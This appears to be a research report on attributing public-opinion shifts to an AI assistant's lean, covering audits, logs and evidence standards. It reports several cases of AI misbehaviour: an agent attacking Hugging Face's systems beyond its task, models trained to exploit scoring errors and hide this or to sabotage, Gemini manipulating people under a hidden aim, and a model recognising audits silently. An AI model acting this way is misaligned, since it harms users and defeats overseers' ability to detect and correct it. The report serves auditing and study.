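Finding the account behind an action does not show whether the idea came from the agent or a person. Chocron and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which an agent attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its evaluations. The source became clear only when the two investigations connected. This showed that the agent was OpenAI's, but not whether anyone there had told it to attack. Chocron and colleagues cite the incident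 as a case of an agent departing from its assigned task.

Knowing who holds the account behind an agent can still change which explanations are plausible. If 40 agents that promote road pricing all trace back to one campaign group's account, the group probably told them to do it. If they trace back to 40 unconnected hobbyists, a single campaign is less likely. The investigator would then need to find out what each hobbyist had told their agent, and whether the agents shared a model or platform instructions.

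## Evidence that only the developer or platform holds

Outside tests can show that an assistant favours a policy such as road pricing. The company that runs it can also look up who received the favourable answers, when the assistant began giving them and what the company's staff intended.

### What a company's records can settle

Exposure logs record who received which answers. Suppose national support for road pricing rose by four points, or 2 million of a country's 50 million adults, and the logs show that 600,000 people asked the assistant about it that year. Even if the assistant had converted all of them, they would account for less than a third of the rise, unless they persuaded others. Logs can therefore rule out a large direct effect, but they can't show how many people changed their minds. If the company first released the favourable version to a random share of users, an investigator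 could use its records of who got it to survey both groups and compare them as in any randomised experiment.

A full history of versions and prompts shows what changed and when. Cen and colleagues could not explain why answers from several Claude and GPT models shifted on 3 September 2024. Anthropic's and OpenAI's release records would show whether either company had changed anything that day. The history should come from the system that delivers the prompts, because a copy that staff update by hand can omit lines, as xAI's public copy did.

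Training records are the best evidence of intent. If the guidance for people who rate answers told them to prefer support for road pricing, the lean was deliberate. If the guidance was neutral and the raters preferred such answers anyway, the lean was probably accidental. A deliberate lean may leave only a small trace. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained models to have hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. One of their two methods used just 3,000 example conversations showing the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. An investigator should look for small, specialised datasets as well as written instructions. Even if the records are clean, staff may have compared several versions and released the one whose politics they liked.

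Training records can also reveal mistakes. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or Arabic. Anthropic found a likely cause in the training data, where someone had translated questions into English but left the answers in the original language (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

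A developer can use stored copies of earlier models to find when a lean appeared. Suppose a model's lean towards road pricing is 1 point after training on web text, 2 after training on example answers, and 9 after training on user ratings. The ratings stage is then the most likely cause, and the developer can check this by repeating that stage with different ratings. It can also test versions it has withdrawn from public use.

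### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Conversation logs are too private and too numerous for researchers to read one by one. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to examine 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, replace their moral judgments with the model's, or hand over decisions that depend on their values. The method had four steps.

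1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential.
3. Opus summarised the relevant behaviour in the conversations.
4. Software grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group without quoting users word for word.

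About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) showed severe potential for false beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software.

These rates are rough. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is an easy standard on a four-level scale. Always answering "mild" would meet it for every conversation that people had not rated severe. Small errors also matter when the behaviour is rare. The 0.076% represents about 1,140 conversations, and about 600 of those would be mistakes if Opus wrongly rated 1 in 2,500 harmless conversations as severe.

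Flagged conversations do not measure belief change, because the researchers could see what people typed but not what they believed before or afterwards. They also examined each conversation in isolation. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief, such as "you've opened my eyes", appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Other users may have changed their minds without saying so, and some who did say so might have reached the same belief without Claude. The most common problem was that Claude agreed with what users already suspected.

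The ratings also don't record which side of a political question Claude favoured, so the study could flag many conversations about road pricing even if Claude pushed some users towards it and others away from it, and the effects cancelled out. The study might miss a slight tilt in otherwise accurate answers. An investigator could adapt the method by having the judge also record which side each answer favours.

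Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025, soon after Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were released. The researchers do not attribute the rise to those models, because it was gradual and the kinds of people who rate conversations may have changed. Because the best data may soon be deleted, an investigator who suspects steering should immediately ask the company to preserve its logs.

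Users gave a thumbs-up to flagged conversations more often than to conversations in general, so training on approval might encourage this behaviour. The researchers tested this on a preference model, which scores answers during training. Claude wrote 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest did not much change how common such replies were. A developer could run a similar test on matched answers for and against road pricing. If its preference model consistently scored the favourable answers higher, that would be good evidence of how the lean arose.

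### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

A model might use manipulative techniques often without persuading anyone, or rarely but with great effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) therefore measures propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative cues, which get around a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change compared with a control group.

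Across nine experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India rated their view on a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. They then learned more about the question in one of three ways, rated their view again, and had a chance to act on it, including with money.

| Group | Source of information | Instructions to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit steering | Conversation with Gemini 3 Pro | Pursue a hidden aim using particular manipulative cues |
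| Non-explicit steering | Conversation with Gemini 3 Pro | Pursue a hidden aim, but do not deceive or invent facts |
| Control | Cards that favoured one side | None |

Gemini could manipulate people when instructed to, and could change both beliefs and behaviour. The results differed between subjects and countries. How often it used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people, so an investigator can't work out the effect on opinion by counting such cues in an assistant's logs.

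Both versions of Gemini had a hidden aim, so the experiments do not measure any lean Gemini has without one. The control group's cards were also one-sided. If cards about road pricing moved people by 6 points and a conversation moved them by 9, the measured effect of the conversation would be only 3 points.

Outsiders could repeat most of this through an API, since Akbulut and colleagues published their materials. Unlike them, the developer can run the experiment before releasing a model, then check its logs to see how often the same cues appear in ordinary use.

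### Searching a model for a hidden goal

If an assistant is pursuing a goal, the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, may contain evidence of it. Researchers test whether an audit could detect such a goal by planting one in a model and asking other people to look for it.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain, the model first read invented documents claiming that such scoring systems share 52 odd preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that in earlier work, success at this task depended crucially on access to the training data.

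Questioning a model is not always enough to reveal its objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model and trained it to resist interrogation. It then almost never revealed its objective, even to a questioner who already knew it. One feature of its activations did respond when it acted on the planted preferences, but nobody tested whether this would have helped a team that didn't already know the objective.

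A newer method can identify a model's objective without the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description, rewarding accurate reconstruction. AI investigators used these descriptions to identify the 2025 model's objective. An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits activations into separate features. It revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the objective behind them. In the road-pricing case, a sparse autoencoder might similarly show that an assistant favours the policy, while the newer method might also show why.

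The descriptions often contain false details, though their general themes are more reliable. If one suggests that the assistant is trying to persuade a sceptical driver, the investigator should alter that part of the activations and see whether the answer changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.6. If its instructions said that even numbers earned a reward, the model usually gave an even number when asked for an odd one. When they changed its internal representation of a reward into one of a penalty, it gave odd numbers more often.

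The same method can reveal when a model suspects it is being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions showed this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten evaluations Opus never mentioned it. An assistant trying to promote road pricing might therefore behave well in an audit because it recognised the audit.

### What it means to find no goal

Human teams can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors for reliable statistics, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Researchers have therefore begun to use AI investigators, which can start afresh each time. *AuditBench* provides 56 test models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which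 has the test model continue many pieces of raw text. On the hardest type of model, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%.

One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when users discussed specific laws. The table shows how often the investigator found this behaviour in one model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs, out of 16 |
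|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Activation oracle, a model that answers questions about activations | 14 |
| Forcing the first words of many answers | 15 |
| Continuing many pieces of raw text | 15 |

These results show that a narrow political lean can easily go unnoticed in a general conversation. They probably overstate how well the tools would work on an unfamiliar model, because the researchers used this same model while developing the tools. The two best tools don't read activations, so access to a model's internals is not always the most useful kind.

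The overall success rates also rest on lenient scoring. Each run ended with ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted it as a success if any of them was right. A real investigator would have to test all ten. But a stronger model than Haiku might do better.

Failing to find a hidden goal is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that an assistant has a hidden goal of promoting road pricing. If an audit would find such a goal 35.5% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers that chance only to (0.2 × 0.645) ÷ (0.2 × 0.645 + 0.8) ≈ 14%. The remaining chance could be higher, because a goal that emerged gradually in training may be harder to find than one that researchers planted.

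Audits do better when the model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an AI investigator caught all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. The audit flagged neither of two harmless models, but two is too few to show that false alarms are rare. An audit that wrongly flagged 30% of harmless models would still clear both about half the time.

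### Who can demand the evidence

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets approved researchers request some of this data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to European Commission guidance (2025), the researchers must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or measures against them, and publish their results free of charge. Companies must document the data they hand over, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a page from the Croatian regulator HAKOM. This documentation includes change logs, though they may not cover changes to a system prompt.

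On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The new duties include risk assessments, independent audits and data access, but they concern ChatGPT's search function. Its 159.1 million users are only some of ChatGPT's total (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Answers about road pricing that ChatGPT gives without searching may fall outside these duties.

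Getting data has been slow. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a request for TikTok data that researchers filed on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator told them they had not met five of the seven conditions, including proof of their independence from commercial interests. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026 and that nobody had yet obtained data. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators met the companies on 19 May to help advance the first requests.

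The EU's AI Act requires developers to document how they train and test general-purpose models. Developers of the largest models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that neither law clearly requires a company to check whether its model tilts the opinions in people's posts. A tilt that is not illegal, false or discriminatory may not count as a systemic risk. The AI Act has stricter rules for systems intended to influence elections, but a tool for polishing posts is not intended for that.

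Tsirtsis and colleagues think the AI Act could apply if research established that these tools influence opinion or voting. But much of the evidence for this is in the companies' logs. Article 40 of the DSA partly solves this problem, because it covers research to detect risks as well as to understand known ones, and the DSA's list of risks includes harm to civic discourse and elections. Researchers can therefore argue for access without first proving harm. The more serious problem is that a company might not have to correct a lean even after researchers find one.

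In the United States, AI companies have promised to use outside auditors under the White House accord of September 2026. These auditors will help with a case like road pricing only if their work covers political lean and they can publish their findings.

### When a company investigates itself

Anthropic staff worked on the disempowerment study and the hidden-goal audits, and Google DeepMind staff ran the manipulation experiments. Both companies published some unflattering results, which counts in their favour, but outsiders don't know what they chose not to study or publish. A company can mislead with accurate results if it publishes them selectively. For example, it could test 20 topics, find a lean on four, and publish only ten of the 16 results that showed no lean.

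Claude models rated Claude's conversations in the disempowerment study, and an AI judge may share the biases of the model it scores. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, so other companies can apply them to their own conversations, but outsiders can't re-rate the Claude conversations.

An outside auditor can reduce these problems by choosing the topics, drawing the sample and using judges from other companies. Like the terms of the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments, the contract should also prevent the company from blocking publication. Those experiments also showed that a company can change its system while researchers are studying it.

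The company could publish a digital fingerprint of its prompts and model files every day. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing about the files' contents but changes if anyone alters them. An auditor could later use it to confirm that the company had handed over the files it held on a given day, but would still need server records to show that the company was running those files.

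## Combining the evidence into a verdict

The case in this section and all its figures are invented. In a country of 50 million adults, large polls show that support for road pricing has risen from 46% to 50% in a year. A journalist publishes screenshots of a popular assistant praising the policy and suggests the assistant has swayed the public. Before collecting any answers, an investigator writes down the questions, the baseline, the rival explanations and the four claims that an accusation requires.

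| Test | Result | Explanation it weakens | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 new answers from the product, scored blind by an AI judge | Lean of 10 points towards road pricing, against equal treatment of both sides | Chance, or a journalist's choice of screenshots | Remove user history and web search |
| New accounts, search off | 9 points | Personalisation, or planted web pages | Replace the operator's instructions |
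| Same model, neutral instructions | 8 points | The operator's instructions | Try other products that use the model |
| Three other companies' products | 7 to 9 points | The operator's instructions | Have people re-score the answers |
| Blind human scoring of a sample from the last two tests | 8 points | A slanted AI judge | Measure reach |
| The company's usage logs | 10% of adults asked about road pricing | The assistant as the main cause of the rise | Run an experiment on people who ask |
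| Experiment with 2,400 people | Support 3 points higher (95% interval −1 to 7) | A very large effect on users | Run a larger experiment and measure spillover |

### Updating the odds

To judge whether the lean comes from the model or from the operator's instructions, the investigator can calculate a likelihood ratio for each finding, which is the probability of the finding if the model is responsible divided by its probability if the operator is. The investigator then multiplies the prior odds that the model is responsible by this ratio to get the updated odds.

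The investigator starts at odds of 1 to 2 that the lean comes from the model rather than the operator, because researchers traced the clearest published case, X's "Explain this post", to an instruction. The probability that the lean persists under neutral instructions is 0.8 if it comes from the model and 0.2 if it comes from the operator, since the test can go wrong, for example because of an instruction that outsiders can't see. The lean persists, so the odds that it comes from the model become (1 ÷ 2) × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 2 to 1.

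The lean also appears in other products that use the model. The probability of this is 0.6 if the model is responsible for the lean and 0.1 if the operator is. If the two findings are independent, the odds that the model is responsible rise to 2 × (0.6 ÷ 0.1) = 12 to 1, or a probability of 12 ÷ 13 = 92%.

The findings are not independent, because the same AI judge scored both sets of answers and a slanted judge could have produced both results. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of an encyclopedia that xAI's Grok writes, found that the choice of AI judge materially affects how biased a text appears. Suppose that, if the operator is responsible, there is a 10% chance that the judge is slanted enough to find a lean everywhere. That chance accounts for half of the 0.2 and all of the 0.1, so the probability of both findings is 0.1, five times the 0.02 that independence implies. If the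 model is responsible, the probability of both is at most 0.6. The odds are therefore at most (1 ÷ 2) × (0.6 ÷ 0.1) = 3 to 1, or 75%, and the test with neutral instructions adds nothing to the test of other products.

Human scoring can bring the odds back to 12 to 1 without assuming independence. If people have a 0.8 probability of finding the lean when it is real, and 0.2 when the AI judge reported it in error, their agreement multiplies the odds of 3 to 1 by 4.

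The human scorers must also work blind, including to the AI judge's conclusions. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), which gives advice on investigating nurses and doctors suspected of murder, explains why. If a pathologist knows that a suspect was on duty and calls a death suspicious partly for that reason, the court may count the suspect's presence twice.

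The odds also compare only two explanations. Suppose the investigator had never turned search off, and planted web pages had initially seemed as likely as a tendency of the model. Products that retrieve the same pages would show the lean whatever their instructions, so planted pages could predict both findings as well as the model explanation does. The odds would then be 12 for the model, 1 for the operator and 12 for planted pages, giving the model a share of 12 ÷ 25 = 48%. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) guards against this error by requiring that a change in climate match the expected response to the suspected cause and not match plausible alternatives.

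### The weakest claim governs

The 92% figure concerns only where the lean comes from. To find out whether the lean moved opinion, the investigator has 1,200 people ask the normal assistant about road pricing and another 1,200 ask a version adjusted to remove the lean. Support ends up 3 points higher in the first group. Since 10% of adults asked the assistant about the policy, and assuming they didn't influence anyone else, the implied effect on national support is 0.3 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.7.

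The investigator decided in advance that "moved opinion" would mean adding at least 0.4 points, a tenth of the rise. The standard error of the national estimate is about 0.2 points, so this threshold is half a standard error above the estimate. Someone with no earlier view of the effect's size would put the chance that the true effect reaches the threshold at about 30%. Kalla's finding that eight weeks of stealth persuasion had little effect is a reason to lower that figure, and spillover is a reason to raise it.

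The full claim is that the model caused the lean and that the lean moved opinion. If the 30% chance that the lean moved opinion is the same whatever caused it, the chance that both parts are true is 0.92 × 0.30 ≈ 28%. More tests of the lean's source would barely change this figure, because even certainty that the model caused the lean would raise it only to 30%.

Scientists at an expert meeting of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly recommended giving each step in an attribution its own level of confidence (IPCC, 2010). They noted that confidence in the whole will generally be similar to or weaker than confidence in the weakest step. A case can also be weak even if none of its claims is obviously weak. If four independent claims are each 90% likely, the chance that all four are true is 66% (0.9⁴).

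The evidence that the model is the main cause is much weaker. For the model's lean to add 2 of the 4 points, either it would have to move the people who asked by 20 points, which is far outside the experiment's interval, or spillover would have to multiply the estimated effect almost sevenfold.

### Standards from other fields

Intelligence analysts separate how likely a claim is from how good the evidence for it is. For example, someone who has tested a coin thoroughly can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules for US intelligence agencies, defines "unlikely" as a probability of 20 to 45%, "likely" as 55 to 80%, and "very likely" as 80 to 95%. It also bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

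The rules don't define "high confidence," and the National Intelligence University found that agencies use such terms inconsistently. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) defines them. High confidence generally requires high-quality information, though a high-confidence judgment can still be wrong. Moderate confidence requires credible information that isn't good enough or corroborated enough for a higher rating. Low confidence means the information is questionable or poorly corroborated.

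*Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a robust attribution needs independent indicators from at least two of three kinds of evidence: technical traces, behaviour, and context such as who benefits. Independence is hard to achieve even in the paper's own worked example, a campaign about corruption in Ukraine. The example lists simultaneous posting as technical evidence and coordinated posting as behavioural evidence, which looks like counting much the same observation twice. It also labels confidence of 80% and above "high", while two frameworks in the paper's table of confidence scales label the same range "very high". An investigator should therefore give a number with every label.

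Cybersecurity analysts can publish a useful finding before they know who is responsible for an attack. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, first groups related attacks without naming anyone. It usually tracks such a group for at least six months before treating it as the work of a single attacker, and names an attacker only with strong evidence from several reliable sources. Governments are often less careful. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* found that only some official accusations mentioned evidence and few gave a level of confidence or likelihood.

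Epidemiologists separate the strength of the evidence that something causes harm from the size of the harm. The World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC (2019), calls evidence from human studies "sufficient" when researchers can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. It calls the evidence "limited" when a causal explanation is credible but researchers can't rule those out, and "inadequate" when the studies are too poor, inconsistent or imprecise to support a conclusion either way.

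Researchers can sometimes establish a cause without an experiment. IARC describes the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and a 1965 paper by Hill as landmarks for explaining how to do this with observational studies of people. But an assistant's effect on opinion is probably too small to separate from other differences between users and non-users, so the stronger claims about opinion should require an experiment or a good natural experiment.

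### Graded wording for a finding

These standards suggest the following wording for claims about an assistant.

| Wording | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| "The outputs lean" | An audit with topics, questions and baseline fixed in advance, blind scoring, and a repeat with new questions |
| "The lean comes from the model" | The lean persists when the instructions, users and search results change, and no single fault could explain all the tests |
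| "The lean changes users' opinions" | A randomised experiment whose control group uses a version without the lean, with an interval that excludes zero |
| "The model contributed to the shift" | All of the above, data on how many people met the lean, and a population estimate whose interval excludes zero |
| "The model caused the shift" | Two independent designs that attribute most of the shift to the model, and tests showing that the main rivals cannot account for it |

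An investigator can establish that a product changes users' opinions without knowing whether the model or the operator is responsible. The finding should then name the product and leave the model out. In the invented case, the evidence supports only the first two wordings, so the investigator writes:

> The assistant's answers favour road pricing by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with equal treatment of both sides. This lean very likely (92%) comes from the model rather than the operator's instructions. We have only moderate confidence in that judgment because we could not inspect the operator's full instructions. It is unlikely (28%) that the model has a lean of its own that added 0.4 points or more to national support. We have low confidence in this estimate because it depends on one experiment and leaves out spillover. We found no evidence about whether anyone intended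 the lean. A larger experiment could change our view of the effect, and the developer's training records could change our view of the cause.

### Errors of inference

**Choosing topics after seeing results.** The journalist noticed road pricing because the assistant praised it and support was rising. This combination is common even if assistants have no effect on opinion. If ten assistants each lean towards 30 of 100 policies, and 20 of the 100 gain at least four points in a year, there will be about 10 × 30 × 0.2 = 60 cases of an assistant leaning towards a policy that is gaining support. Green and colleagues make the same point using a couple who won two lotteries on one day. One estimate put the odds against this at 26 trillion to one, but few people concluded that the lotteries were rigged, because so many people play.

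**Testing many topics.** An investigator who tests 20 topics and reports the largest lean will probably exaggerate it, because it may be the largest partly by luck. Collecting new answers on that topic gives a fairer estimate. The report should also list the other 19 results.

**A small chance of coincidence does not prove guilt.** Green and colleagues describe the 1988 trial of Jane Bolding, an American nurse. She was the primary nurse on duty for 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five in comparable periods. An expert testified that the chance of so many arrests happening by coincidence was about one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her because the statistics at most placed her at the scene. Even if the expert's figure was right, it did not rule out other causes, such as sicker patients. Similarly, a tiny *p*-value in an audit makes chance an implausible explanation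 for the lean, but does not show whether the model or the operator caused it.

Green and colleagues warn that hospital managers may find it easier to blame one bad employee than their own staffing decisions. An AI company may similarly prefer to blame an operator, a user or a rogue employee. The investigator needs the company's data, but the company has an interest in the verdict, so independent experts should help draw up the list of possible causes.

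**Treating a lack of evidence as a finding of safety.** The experiment's interval includes both zero and a national effect of 0.7 points, so it would be misleading for the company to announce that researchers found no effect. When IARC cannot classify a substance, it states that this is not a finding of safety. Before concluding that the evidence suggests a substance does not cause cancer, it requires several consistent, high-quality studies that cover the full range of human exposure and leave little room for a harmful effect. A comparable standard for the assistant would require several good studies, covering light and heavy users, that all put the national effect below 0.4 points.

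**Inferring intent from effect.** If the head of the company has invested in road-toll technology, the company has a motive, but it would have the same motive if the lean were accidental. Smith and colleagues treat who benefits as contextual evidence only, and grade a government's responsibility from ignoring a campaign to running it. An investigator could similarly grade a company by whether it didn't know about the lean, knew and did nothing, rewarded it in training, or ordered it. Each grade needs its own evidence, such as a warning that staff read or an instruction they wrote. The size of the effect on voters doesn't help to choose between the grades.

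### False accusations and missed cases

Both kinds of mistake have had terrible results in medicine. *Statistics and Serial Killer Nurses* (2021) discusses Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse who was arrested in 2001, received a life sentence, and was declared innocent only in 2010. A British court convicted the doctor Harold Shipman of murdering 15 patients, and investigators suspected many more. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Dealing with uncertainty in medical murder cases* (2022), statisticians argued that better monitoring of deaths could have saved some of his victims.

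A false accusation against an assistant would harm the company and could leave the real cause, such as a covert campaign, untouched. It might also lead the company to remove accurate information about road pricing, and give opponents an excuse to dismiss views that people had reached independently. If investigators miss a real case, the assistant's lean can keep influencing millions of people, perhaps during a referendum that nobody can rerun.

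If *p* is the probability that an accusation is true, the accusation is worth making when *p* times the harm of missing a real case exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm of a false accusation. If *p* is 28%, missing a real case would have to be more than 0.72 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 2.6 times as harmful as a false accusation. People will disagree about how harmful each error is, so the investigator should report the probability separately from any recommendation.

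Some actions make sense at much lower probabilities. If an unnecessary request to preserve logs does a hundredth as much harm as a missed case, the request is worth making whenever the chance of a real case exceeds about 1%. In the invented example, the investigator can also publish the finding that the lean very likely comes from the model, ask the developer to correct or explain the lean, and seek funding for a larger experiment, without claiming that the model has shifted public opinion.
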